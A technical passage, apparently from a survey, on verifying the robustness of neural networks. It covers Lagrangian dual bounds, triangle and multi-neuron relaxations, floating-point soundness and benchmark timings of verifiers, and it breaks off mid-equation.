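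Murray's own remedy also bounds the rounding error over the whole input set. In 32-bit arithmetic, this lowers the share of test images that a method certifies and the network classifies correctly, as the table shows. The 32-bit figures for GPUPoly, a verifier that uses linear bounds, are too favorable because Murray's adjusted version leaves out some of the rounding and had to cover a smaller set of perturbations.

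| Images | Murray, ignoring rounding | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, ignoring rounding | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

Neither method lost any certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, so running the deployed network at that precision is a simple option where speed allows. Jia and Rinard instead suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding to the nearest multiple removes the errors. They warn against relying on verifying a slightly larger perturbation, because the extra margin isn't guaranteed to cover the rounding errors.

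General software verifiers can model floating-point code directly, but they have difficulty with neural networks. In the benchmark of *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the verifier ESBMC solved 162 of 912 problems, gave no wrong answers, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another verifier, PeSCo, certified 10 false properties. According to Murray, most specialised neural network verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, assume real arithmetic throughout. A certificate should therefore state which arithmetic it covers.

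### What a positive bound means

A positive bound doesn't show that the property is false. In the two-neuron network, for example, no multipliers can prove the true property $y \le 2.5$.

The solution to the inner problem is a good place to look for a real violation. It includes an input $x^0$ from the input set, which can be checked with one forward pass through the network. At the multipliers $(-0.5, -0.5)$, one such input is $(1, 0)$, where the output is 2. This satisfies $y \le 2.5$ but would be a counterexample to $y \le 1.9$. If the input doesn't violate the property, an attack can start from it and follow the gradient. Each step of the subgradient search can supply a new starting point.

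Only running the network on an input can show a violation. The hidden values in the inner problem's solution are not evidence of one, because there may be no input that produces them.

The result of that run can also depend on the implementation. Jia and Rinard's images changed the label on some implementations but not others, so a violation of $10^{-7}$ may disappear on different hardware. The test should use the deployed implementation and confirm that the stored input is still in the input set after any rounding of its pixels. Refuting the property for the real-number network requires a run that uses exact arithmetic or tracks its rounding error.

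If no attack succeeds, the verdict is "unknown". The best attack and the dual bound still give lower and upper limits on the largest output, which are 2 and 3 in the example. More steps may narrow this interval if the dual bound is still falling. Once it has levelled off, only tighter neuron ranges, a tighter relaxation or splitting into cases can lower it further.

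## How tight the bound can be, compared with linear programming

For a ReLU network, the lowest bound that any choice of multipliers can give equals the optimum of Ehlers's 2017 linear program.

### The triangle relaxation

Take a ReLU whose range $[\underline z, \overline z]$ extends to both sides of zero. Over this range, the graph of $x = \max(z, 0)$ consists of two straight segments that meet at the origin. A linear program can't contain this equation, because linear constraints always describe a convex set and the bent graph isn't convex. Ehlers replaced the graph with its convex hull, the triangle with corners $(\underline z, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(\overline z, \overline z)$. Three inequalities describe it:

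$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x \le \frac{\overline z\,(z - \underline z)}{\overline z - \underline z}.$$

For the range $[-2, 2]$, the last inequality is $x \le 1 + z/2$. At $z = 1$ the ReLU outputs 1, but the triangle allows any value from 1 to 1.5.

A ReLU whose range lies on one side of zero keeps its exact equation, $x = z$ or $x = 0$. The linear program maximises $c^\top x^L + d$ subject to these constraints, together with the linear-layer equations and the neuron ranges. Every actual run of the network satisfies all of them, so the optimum is an upper bound on $p^\star$.

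### Why the best dual bound equals this optimum

Salman and colleagues prove that the dual bound is no tighter than the linear program's, even though the dual's inner problem uses the exact activation functions and the linear program loosens them.

When the multipliers are fixed, each neuron's piece is the maximum of $\mu z - \lambda x$ over the points $(z, x)$ on the graph of its activation function. Enlarging the graph to its convex hull doesn't change this maximum. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points on the graph, and the value of a linear expression there is the same weighted average of its values at those points, which can't exceed the largest of them. For a ReLU, the hull is a triangle and the maximum is at a corner. The three corners are the three candidates that a program checks in the inner problem.

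To apply this to the whole network, we replace each $h(z)$ in the Lagrangian with a new variable $\tilde x$, where the pair $(z, \tilde x)$ may lie anywhere in the hull. This doesn't change the dual function. Any point that satisfies the linear program's constraints, with $\tilde x = x$, is a candidate in the inner problem and makes every penalty zero, so $g(\mu, \lambda)$ is at least the linear program's optimum for any multipliers. By strong duality for linear programs, some multipliers reach this optimum exactly.

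For ReLU networks, this is Theorem 2 of the 2018 paper. Dvijotham and colleagues proved it algebraically, starting from the dual of Ehlers's linear program. That dual has two nonnegative multipliers for each undecided ReLU, one for the triangle's upper edge and one for its lower edges. They replaced the two multipliers with their difference, $\lambda$, which can have either sign, and minimised over what remained. This gives the neuron piece $\max(\mu \underline z, 0, (\mu - \lambda)\overline z)$.

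### Smooth activations and max-pooling

Salman and colleagues extended the result to other activation functions, with the convex hull in place of the triangle. Their Theorem 4.2 states that the best dual bound is the same for the exact network and the network with hulls, provided that no pre-activation feeds two outputs of the same activation layer. This condition holds for functions applied to each neuron separately and for max-pooling over windows that don't overlap.

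Theorem 4.1 states that strong duality holds for the relaxed problem if the input set is convex and the slopes of the hull's upper and lower boundaries are bounded. Corollary 4.3 combines the two theorems for the ReLU, step function, ELU, sigmoid, tanh, polynomials and max-pooling with separate windows. For all of these, the best dual bound equals the best bound from relaxing each layer to its convex hull, if both use the same neuron ranges.

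Theorem 4.1 needed a new proof because Slater's condition, the usual condition for strong duality, can fail in a network. It requires a point that strictly satisfies every inequality constraint. If a ReLU has zero weights, a bias of −1 and the range $[-1, 1]$, its pre-activation can only be −1. The upper and lower edges of the triangle meet there, so no such point exists. Salman and colleagues instead showed that a small change to the constraints changes the optimum by at most a proportional amount.

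With a sigmoid, the relaxed problem is not a linear program. On $[-4, 4]$, the hull's upper boundary is a straight line from the left end of the graph to a point of tangency at $z \approx 1.54$, and follows the curve from there. The dual search evaluates the inner problem on the graph itself, so it avoids the description of this boundary that a conventional solver would need for every neuron. Salman and colleagues recommend the dual for such activations for this reason and because it can be stopped at any time.

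For networks with max-pooling, the dual bound can be tighter than the bound from Ehlers's linear program, because the program's max-pooling constraints are looser than the hull. For example, if $z_1$ lies in $[0, 2]$ and $z_2$ in $[1, 3]$, Ehlers's upper constraint on the output $x$ becomes $x \le z_1 + z_2$. This allows $x = 3$ at the point $(2, 1)$, where the larger input is 2. With $\mu = (1, -2)$ and $\lambda = -1$, the inner problem has optimal value 2 when solved exactly and 3 under Ehlers's constraints.

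The equivalence also reduces the number of multipliers to search over. If the activation ranges follow directly from the pre-activation ranges, they add nothing to the relaxation. A program can then set $\lambda^{l-1} = (W^l)^\top \mu^l$, as in the fast backward pass, without raising the lowest bound it could reach. For the classifier with 810 multipliers, this leaves 410.

### A true property that no multipliers can prove

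In the two-neuron network, write $y_1 = \max(x_1 + x_2, 0)$ and $y_2 = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ for the activations, so that the output is $y = y_1 + y_2$. The linear program requires $y_i \le 1 + z_i/2$, and therefore

$$y \le 2 + \tfrac12 (z_1 + z_2) = 2 + x_1 \le 3.$$

The linear program reaches its maximum of 3 at the input $(1, 0)$, where both pre-activations are 1 and the triangles allow both activations to be 1.5. This matches the best dual bound. The network's actual maximum is 2, so the relaxation gap is 1, and no choice of multipliers gives a bound low enough to prove that $y \le 2.5$, even though the property holds.

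Tightening the neuron ranges doesn't help here, because each pre-activation can reach both −2 and 2. The gap arises because the relaxation treats the neurons separately. The point $(1, 1.5)$ in each triangle is a weighted average of $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, 0)$, with weights 3/4 and 1/4. But the two pre-activations can't both be 2, since $|z_1| + |z_2|$ equals twice the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, which is at most 2. If one inner problem covers both neurons and includes this constraint, even zero multipliers give the exact bound of 2.

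The gap can be far larger in bigger networks of the same kind. The weight matrix here has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. We can double its size by arranging four copies in a square and reversing the signs in the bottom right one. Repeating this gives a network with $n$ inputs between −1 and 1 and $n$ ReLUs, each with an exact pre-activation range of $[-n, n]$. The output is again the sum of the activations.

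| ReLUs | True maximum | Best dual bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 16 | 40 | 136 |
| 64 | 288 | 2,080 |
| 256 | 2,176 | 32,896 |

In these networks, the squares of the pre-activations sum to at most $n^2$, so the pre-activations can't all be large at once. The triangle relaxation doesn't include this constraint, and the ratio of its bound to the true value grows roughly as $\sqrt n$.

Some undecided ReLUs loosen the bound more than others. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) derives an upper limit on the looseness of a simpler relaxation, which encloses each activation between two parallel lines. The limit depends on the vertical distance between the lines. For a ReLU this distance is $-\underline z \overline z / (\overline z - \underline z)$, which is also the height of the triangle at $z = 0$. It is 1 for the range $[-2, 2]$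 but less than 0.1 for $[-0.1, 2]$. A network is therefore easier to verify if most of its ReLUs are decided or nearly decided.

### How loose the limit is on trained networks

Salman and colleagues measured the gap by solving the linear programs in full. For each image, they solved two programs per hidden neuron to find its range, using the ranges from earlier layers, and then one program for each wrong label. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time across 1,000 machines.

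The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column gives a lower limit on the true error rate under perturbation, and the other three columns give upper limits. The exact solver used mixed-integer programming and sometimes ran out of time, so its figures can also be higher than the true rate. The fast dual method is Kolter and Wong's, which uses a single backward pass.

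| Training and perturbation size | Attack | Exact solver | Full linear programs | Fast dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For verification, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For verification, 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

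For the adversarially trained network at 0.1, the exact solver proved an error rate of at most 34.37%, while the linear programs could only prove at most 61.59%. At least 27% of the test images are therefore robust, but no layer-wise relaxation of this kind can prove it. A search over multipliers that starts from the fast dual method and uses equally good ranges could lower the verified error by at most about 10 percentage points.

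The experiments included an adversarially trained network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, for which interval arithmetic gives exact pre-activation ranges. At 0.1, the linear programs still only proved an error of at most 60.14%, compared with 30.81% for the exact solver. Almost all of that difference must come from relaxing the neurons separately, so loose ranges aren't the main cause of the gap.

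For networks trained with Kolter and Wong's bound, the linear programs came within 3 percentage points of the exact answer. But this training can make a network much less accurate. The network trained for perturbations of 0.3 misclassified 39.22% of the test images even without perturbation.

In another experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest perturbation at which each method could still prove robustness, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest perturbation the linear programs could certify. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times larger. Some of this gap may be due to attacks missing smaller perturbations that would have succeeded, and ten images per dataset is a small sample.

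### Relaxing neurons jointly

The limit applies only to methods that relax each activation separately over its own range. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) obtained tighter bounds than this limit allows while still relaxing one neuron at a time. They used the convex hull of the neuron's output as a function of all its inputs, whereas the triangle relaxation uses only the weighted sum of those inputs.

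In the two-neuron network, the triangle gives $y_1 \le 1 + (x_1 + x_2)/2$. The new hull replaces this constraint with two, $y_1 \le 1 + x_1$ and $y_1 \le 1 + x_2$, whose average is the triangle's constraint. For the other neuron, the hull gives $y_2 \le 1 + x_1$ and $y_2 \le 1 - x_2$. Adding $y_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $y_2 \le 1 - x_2$ gives $y \le 2$, which is exact.

A neuron with 200 inputs can have about $9 \times 10^{60}$ of these constraints, far too many to list. But Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a way to identify the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a program can add constraints only as needed. They also proved that the triangle can exceed the new hull by an amount proportional to the number of inputs. In their experiments, a fast method built on these constraints outperformed solving the full linear program with triangles.

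The Lagrangian method can use the same hull by keeping each ReLU and its inputs together in one inner problem. Whether the ReLU is on or off, the inner problem maximises a linear function over a box with one extra inequality, which a program can solve by sorting the inputs. However, every neuron needs its own copy of its inputs, and every copy needs a multiplier, so the classifier with 810 multipliers would need nearly 200,000.

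Another approach is to add constraints that involve several neurons. In the two-neuron network,

$$\left(y_1 - \tfrac12 z_1\right) + \left(y_2 - \tfrac12 z_2\right) = \tfrac12\bigl(|z_1| + |z_2|\bigr) \le 1,$$

while the triangles only limit each bracket to 1 and therefore the sum to 2. Adding this one constraint also gives the exact bound, since $y \le 1 + x_1 \le 2$.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* applies constraints of this form to only two or three neurons at a time. The method chooses them using a score adapted from verifiers' rules for deciding which neuron to split. It then bounds the sum separately for each on/off combination of the chosen ReLUs, and keeps the loosest result so that the constraint is sound. Two neurons give 4 combinations of signs to bound, three give 20 and four give 72.

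The complete verifier Marabou solved 301 of 344 robustness problems on small MNIST networks with these joint constraints on selected neurons, and 202 without them. A version that generated the constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94, because it usually ran out of time. But on one network with products and a softmax, that version solved all 36 problems, while the selective version solved 29.

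### Splitting into cases

Splitting removes the gap for ReLU networks once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. Each ReLU's graph is then a straight line, which is its own convex hull, so the relaxation is exact. In the Lagrangian method, each case of a split only changes a neuron's range, for example from $[-2, 2]$ to $[0, 2]$.

A single split doesn't always help. If we split the two-neuron network on the sign of $z_1$, the first neuron becomes exact in the case $z_1 \ge 0$, but at the input $(1, 1)$ the triangle still allows $y_2 = 1$, although its true value is 0. Since $y_1 = 2$ at that input, the bound stays at 3. After also splitting on the sign of $z_2$, all four cases have a bound of at most 2. Splitting the input range of $x_2$ at zero, instead of splitting on the neurons' signs, lowers the bound to 2.67 in one step because it narrows the ranges of both neurons. The number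 of cases can grow exponentially, so a tighter bound for each one can save a great deal of work.

### Quadratic penalties

Products of neuron values can also record how neurons depend on each other. A ReLU always satisfies $x(x - z) = 0$, because its output is either 0 or $z$. In the two-neuron network, this is equivalent to $(2y_i - z_i)^2 = z_i^2$. Adding the equations for both neurons gives

$$(2y_1 - z_1)^2 + (2y_2 - z_2)^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 = 2(x_1^2 + x_2^2) \le 4.$$

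Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most $\sqrt 8$. Therefore $2y - 2x_1 \le \sqrt 8$, and $y \le 1 + \sqrt 2 \approx 2.41$. This bound proves $y \le 2.5$, although it isn't exact.

A Lagrangian bound can include such equations by giving them multipliers, but this adds quadratic terms to the inner problem, which then no longer splits into one piece per neuron. The usual way to keep the inner problem solvable is to choose multipliers for which the matrix of quadratic coefficients has no positive eigenvalue. Finding the best such multipliers is a semidefinite program. Neither semidefinite nor layer-wise relaxation is always better. Salman and colleagues note that the layer-wise one can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

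The eigenvalue condition makes semidefinite bounds slow to compute and restricts which multipliers are valid. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a stricter condition that is easier to check. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most its largest row sum, taking absolute values of the off-diagonal entries. With this limit built into the bound, any nonnegative multipliers are valid (though a few must be positive to avoid division by zero), and gradient steps on a graphics processor can improve them.

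Their method is designed for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, which form a ball. Using a separate range for each neuron encloses a ball in a box, and in $n$ dimensions the box's corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is. SDP-CROWN, an earlier 2025 method by some of the same researchers, enclosed the values in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes. The new method also keeps the exact shape that the weight matrix gives to the previous layer's ellipsoid. In the two-neuron network with perturbations of length at most 1, the best dual bound with separate ranges was 2.41. The true joint range is a disc of radius $\sqrt 2$, and maximising over it gives the exact value of 2.

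The table shows the share of test images that each method proved robust. The last column gives the share on which an attack found no violation, so no sound method can exceed it. α-CROWN optimises linear bounds over separate neuron ranges, and β-CROWN adds splitting.

| Network and perturbation length | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Joint bound | Joint bound with splitting | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
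| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 3% | 29.5% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 5% | 24% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

On all four networks, the joint bound verified more inputs without splitting than β-CROWN did with splitting. SDP-CROWN verified only 9% on the last network. It had worked well on networks trained to respond weakly to changes in the input, where Chiu and colleagues gained only 2 to 11.5 percentage points over it without splitting. These comparisons all use Euclidean perturbations, so they don't show how much the method would gain when each pixel has its own limit.

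### One hidden layer: guarantees known in advance

With the methods so far, nobody knows how loose a bound will be before computing it. Dvijotham and colleagues proved two results that do give such a guarantee, for networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and perturbations of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$. Apart from a constant, the function to maximise is

$$F(x) = \sum_i c_i \, h(w_i^\top x + b_i), \qquad \lVert x - \hat x \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

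where $w_i$ contains the weights of hidden neuron $i$, and $c_i$ combines the property with the output layer's weights.

Theorem 3 says that a simple iteration finds the exact maximum if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. It starts at $\hat x$ and repeatedly moves to the edge of the ball in the direction of the current gradient:

$$x \leftarrow \hat x + \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla F(x)}{\lVert \nabla F(x) \rVert}.$$

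Let $\nu$ be the length of the gradient at $\hat x$, and let $M$ be an upper bound on how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. The theorem uses $M = \lVert W^\top \mathrm{diag}(c) \rVert \cdot \lVert \mathrm{diag}(\gamma) W \rVert$, where each norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector and $\gamma_i$ is the largest absolute value of the second derivative of $h$. The condition is $\varepsilon < \nu / (2M)$.

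The condition works because it keeps the function close to linear over the whole ball. The gradient's length is at least $\nu - \varepsilon M$, which is positive, so the maximum can't be inside the ball. At a maximum on the edge, the gradient points straight outwards and the iteration stays where it is. One step of the iteration also shrinks the distance between any two points of the ball by at least the factor

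$$r = \frac{\varepsilon M}{\nu - \varepsilon M} < 1.$$

There can therefore be only one such point, and the iteration must converge to it. After $k$ steps it is at most $\varepsilon r^k$ away. (The paper leaves out the factor $\varepsilon$, and its printed formula for $\nu$ has the matrices in the wrong order, although the proof has them right.)

The iteration approaches the maximum from below. Adding $(\nu + \varepsilon M)\,\varepsilon r^k$ to the current value gives an upper bound, because the gradient is never longer than $\nu + \varepsilon M$.

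For example, if the two-neuron network has sigmoids instead of ReLUs and $\hat x = 0$, then $\nu = 0.5$ and $M \approx 0.192$, so the theorem covers every $\varepsilon$ up to about 1.30. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the first step reaches the input $(1, 0)$ and the iteration stays there. The exact maximum is $2\sigma(1) \approx 1.462$.

Theorem 4 has no limit on $\varepsilon$ but gives an approximate answer. It replaces $F$ with its second-order Taylor approximation around $\hat x$. Maximising a quadratic function over a ball is called a trust-region problem, and there are efficient algorithms that solve it exactly even when the function isn't concave. The result differs from the true maximum by at most $\kappa \varepsilon^3$, where

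$$\kappa = \frac16 \sum_i \eta_i \, |c_i| \, \lVert w_i \rVert^3$$

and $\eta_i$ is the largest absolute value of the third derivative of $h$. Adding $\kappa \varepsilon^3$ to the approximate maximum therefore gives a sound upper bound.

The paper omits the absolute value around $c_i$, which is needed for soundness. If the output is the difference between two sigmoids with weight vectors of equal length, the printed formula gives $\kappa = 0$, as if the approximation were exact. The paper's semidefinite version of the trust-region problem also limits the squared length of the perturbation to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon > 1$ this excludes permitted perturbations, so the computed maximum can be too low.

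In the sigmoid example, $\kappa \approx 0.118$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the approximation gives 1.5, which is 0.038 above the true maximum and well within the guarantee. Halving $\varepsilon$ divides the guaranteed error by eight. But in wide networks with large weights, $\kappa$ and $M$ can be so large that the guarantees are useful only for tiny perturbations. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are strong and that they exclude most practical cases, including ReLU networks, whose gradient is discontinuous.

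## Measured speed and tightness

### Image classifiers in 2018

Dvijotham and colleagues evaluated their bound using the adversarial error rate, the share of test images for which some permitted perturbation produces a wrong label. An attack gave a lower limit on this rate, and the dual bound gave an upper limit.

Most of the tested networks used tanh or sigmoid activations, because for ReLU networks the method can only reproduce the value of Ehlers's linear program. Each pair of an image and a wrong label had a time limit of 300 seconds, so proving one image robust against all nine wrong labels could take up to 45 minutes.

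On MNIST, the two limits nearly coincided for perturbations of up to about 2 pixel units, where a unit is one of 255 grey levels. The gap between them widened for larger perturbations. The semidefinite method of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang gave a useful bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons. This comparison is limited because the semidefinite method handles only one hidden layer. It could not be run on the deeper networks, for which the graphs show it with a vacuous bound.

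The experiments also covered adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Dvijotham and colleagues believed their CIFAR-10 bounds were the first non-trivial ones published, but they described the classifier's quality as "rather poor". Proving that a weak classifier keeps its answer has limited practical value, but the experiment did show that the computation could run on colour images.

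Kolter and Wong, and Raghunathan's group, had already certified much larger perturbations on MNIST, at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26 pixel units. Both groups had trained their networks to make their bounds small, whereas Dvijotham and colleagues used networks trained without regard to the bound. The thirteenfold difference in radius therefore reflects training more than the tightness of the bounds.

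### Stopping a linear-programming solver early

For ReLU networks, the obvious alternative is to solve Ehlers's linear program with a standard solver. If the solver runs out of time, the result depends on the algorithm it uses.

A primal algorithm moves through points that satisfy the linear program's constraints, and the objective rises as it runs. In the earlier two-neuron network, with output $\max(x_1 + x_2, 0) + \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$, it might start at the input $(-1, -1)$ with a value of 0, pass a point with value 1, and finish at the optimum of 3. If it stopped at 1, that value would not be a valid upper bound, because the network outputs 2 at $(1, 0)$.

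An intermediate primal value can show that this relaxation can't prove the property. For example, if the property is $y \le 2.5$ and the solver reaches a feasible point with value 2.6, the solver may as well stop and report "unknown". Evaluating $g$ at the unfinished solver's current multipliers gives a valid bound, but it may not be tight.

The dual simplex algorithm approaches the optimum from above, so each of its steps gives a valid upper bound. But a step typically exchanges only one constraint and requires solving systems of linear equations, while a subgradient step can change every multiplier in the network with about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass.

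Bunel and colleagues tested early stopping on CIFAR-10 images with Gurobi, a commercial solver. They stopped its dual simplex algorithm at the first step to finish after the time their own method needed for 400 iterations. Stopping early made the bounds much worse and hardly reduced the running time. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on smaller problems that arise inside a current verifier. Gurobi, limited to ten dual simplex iterations, took 2.47 seconds per round, while a method that adjusts multipliers directly on a graphics processor took 0.0028 seconds. Their average errors were similar, at 0.0007 and 0.00085 respectively.

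### Timings inside branch and bound

A complete verifier may need thousands of bounds to settle one property, so speed matters more than it does in a single proof. Bunel and colleagues took an existing branch-and-bound verifier for ReLU networks and changed only the method that bounds each subproblem. One version solved the linear program with Gurobi, and another, labelled DSG+, minimised the dual function of Dvijotham and colleagues. They tested the versions on properties of three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, called base, wide and deep, with a limit of one hour per property.

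De Palma and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021. The table shows both sets of results, with the DSG+ figure first in each pair.

| Year and network | Average time (s) | Timeouts | Average number of subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, base | 427 / 1,589 | 6.5% / 10.6% | 5,313 / 1,343 |
| 2020, wide | 1,049 / 2,912 | 20% / 50.7% | 4,518 / 631 |
| 2020, deep | 509 / 3,007 | 9.6% / 54% | 1,992 / 300 |
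| 2021, base | 813 / 1,352 | 20% / 25% | 135,686 / 7,014 |
| 2021, wide | 639 / 1,237 | 13% / 17% | 73,592 / 2,737 |
| 2021, deep | 257 / 783 | 4% / 7% | 21,929 / 848 |

In 2020 the Lagrangian version was 2.8 to 5.9 times as fast. But it ran on a graphics processor and bounded 200 to 300 subproblems at once, while Gurobi ran on a single processor core and bounded them one at a time. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that this may look unfair but argue that parallelism is a large part of what their methods offer.

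The 2021 version ran Gurobi on six cores, with several subproblems in parallel, and the advantage shrank to between 1.7 and 3 times. The change of hardware probably explains much of this, but not necessarily all, because the later tests also used a smaller selection of 100 properties per network. Neither experiment separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware. A solver that runs on graphics processors would be a fairer comparison in principle. However, *GEAR* (2026), which applies verification bounds to general nonlinear optimisation, points out that such solvers speed up one large linear program, whereas branch and bound produces many small ones.

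The last column shows why DSG+ was faster. It stopped after 260 steps per subproblem, so its bounds were usually looser than Gurobi's and it had to split more often, but in the 2021 averages it processed 32 to 79 times as many subproblems per second. The raw counts somewhat exaggerate how loose its bounds were, because a run that times out after an hour stops adding to its count, and Gurobi timed out more often.

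Faster, looser bounds aren't always better, though. De Palma and colleagues also tried bounds that need only one backward pass, taking the better of Kolter and Wong's method and CROWN for each subproblem. On the base network, this version processed about 726,000 subproblems on average and still timed out on 66% of the properties. On the wide network, it timed out on 84%. An iterative search over multipliers took about a thousand times as long as CROWN for a single bound, but the tighter bounds justified the extra time.

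The choice of test problems may also matter. Lu and Kumar assembled them and adjusted each perturbation size until the property reached a certain difficulty for the Gurobi version of the verifier, so the set has no properties that were very easy or far too hard for that version. All three networks were also trained with Kolter and Wong's method, which makes bounds tighter than on an ordinary network.

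### Lagrangian decomposition and better splitting

Bunel and colleagues' method, Lagrangian decomposition, keeps each activation layer together with the linear layer after it and needs only the multipliers $\mu$. For ReLU networks they proved that, with the same $\mu$, its bound is never looser than that of Dvijotham and colleagues, although the best bounds of the two methods are equal. De Palma and colleagues showed that the decomposition amounts to fixing $\lambda^{l-1} = (W^l)^\top \mu^l$. For example, for a hidden ReLU with pre-activation range $[-2, 2]$, $\mu = -0.5$, and $-1$ as its entry of $(W^l)^\top \mu^l$, the two pieces add 3 to the bound with $\lambda = 0$ but only 1 with $\lambda = -1$. In the 2020 tests, a subgradient search over this dual took 377, 920 and 390 seconds on the three networks, and a more elaborate proximal method took 369, 891 and 385. In 2021 the gain over DSG+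 was again modest. The proximal method saved about a fifth of the time on the wide and deep networks but almost none on the base network, where it took 809 seconds against 813.

Much larger savings came from other parts of the verifier. De Palma and colleagues changed the rule for choosing which ReLU to split. The new rule uses quickly computed scores to pick at most two candidates in each layer, computes quick bounds for both halves of each candidate split, and chooses the split whose looser bound is tightest. They also computed the neuron ranges only once, with CROWN and Kolter and Wong's method, instead of updating them after every split. This loosened the bounds of later subproblems but left time for more of them. The verifier also ran more steps per bound when further tightening seemed to help more than further splitting.

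| Version of the verifier | Base (s) | Wide (s) | Deep (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, original splitting rule | 1,352 | 1,237 | 783 |
| Proximal decomposition, original splitting rule | 809 | 499 | 207 |
| With the new splitting rule | 527 | 246 | 31 |
| With ranges computed once | 329 | 230 | 11.4 |
| With an adaptive number of steps | 309 | 166 | 10.5 |

On the deep network, the final system was about 75 times as fast as the Gurobi version, but replacing the solver accounts for less than a factor of four of that speedup. On two larger networks, the final system timed out on 4.9% of properties for the one with 16,643 ReLUs and 14.3% for the one with 49,411, compared with 25.6% and 35.7% for the Gurobi version.

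### What current verifiers use

The leading tools still use that system's design, with fast bounds computed on a graphics processor inside branch and bound, but most of them use a different method to compute the bounds. α,β-CROWN won the annual competition in both 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked it ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. In 2026 it scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Vibecheck, a newcomer that its team built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 2,279. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in both years computed their bounds by linear bound propagation. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural controllers, calls this kind of bound the basis of state-of-the-art verification.

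Linear bound propagation encloses each activation function between two straight lines and substitutes these lines backwards through the network to get a linear function of the input, which is easy to maximise. For a ReLU whose input range includes zero, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line goes through the origin and can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. CROWN sets $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN improves the slopes with gradient steps.

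This is closer to the Lagrangian method than it looks. De Palma and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks every bound of this kind equals the dual function at multipliers that one backward pass computes. The pass works as in Kolter and Wong's method, except that the slope depends on the sign of $\lambda$:

$$\mu^l_k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\overline z^l_k}{\overline z^l_k - \underline z^l_k}\, \lambda^l_k & \text{if } \lambda^l_k < 0, \\[2ex] \alpha^l_k \, \lambda^l_k & \text{if } \lambda^l_k \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

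Changing the plus sign in the two-neuron network to a minus shows the effect of the slope. The output becomes $\max(x_1 + x_2, 0) - \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$, so $\lambda = (-1, 1)$ and the formula gives $\mu = (-0.5, \alpha)$. The first neuron's piece is 1, the second's is 0 for every permitted $\alpha$, and the input piece is $2\max(0.5, \alpha)$. CROWN's rule sets $\alpha = 1$ because the range $[-2, 2]$ extends at least as far above zero as below it, and the bound is 3. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.5 reduces the bound to 2, which is exact because the network outputs 2 at $(1, 1)$.

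A search over slopes is therefore a search over a restricted set of multipliers, and it also gives a valid bound whenever it stops. It needs only one number per undecided ReLU, and the first backward pass already gives a usable bound. However, the multipliers in early layers contain products of slopes from later layers, so the bound is no longer guaranteed to be a convex function of the slopes. *Closing the Loop* reports that optimised slopes give bounds competitive with linear programming. De Palma and colleagues tested CROWN only with its fixed slope rule, so their timings don't show how the 2018 dual would compare with optimised slopes.

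Explicit multipliers are used again when the verifier splits a neuron's range. In the method of Dvijotham and colleagues, a split just narrows that range. Bound propagation instead eliminates the hidden neurons by substitution and then maximises over the whole input set, including inputs that contradict the split. *GEAR* describes how β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier $\beta$ for each split constraint.

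Suppose propagation has produced the upper bound $2x_1 - x_2$, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the current case assumes $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$. Ignoring the assumption gives a bound of 3. Adding $\beta(x_2 - x_1)$ with $\beta \ge 0$ gives

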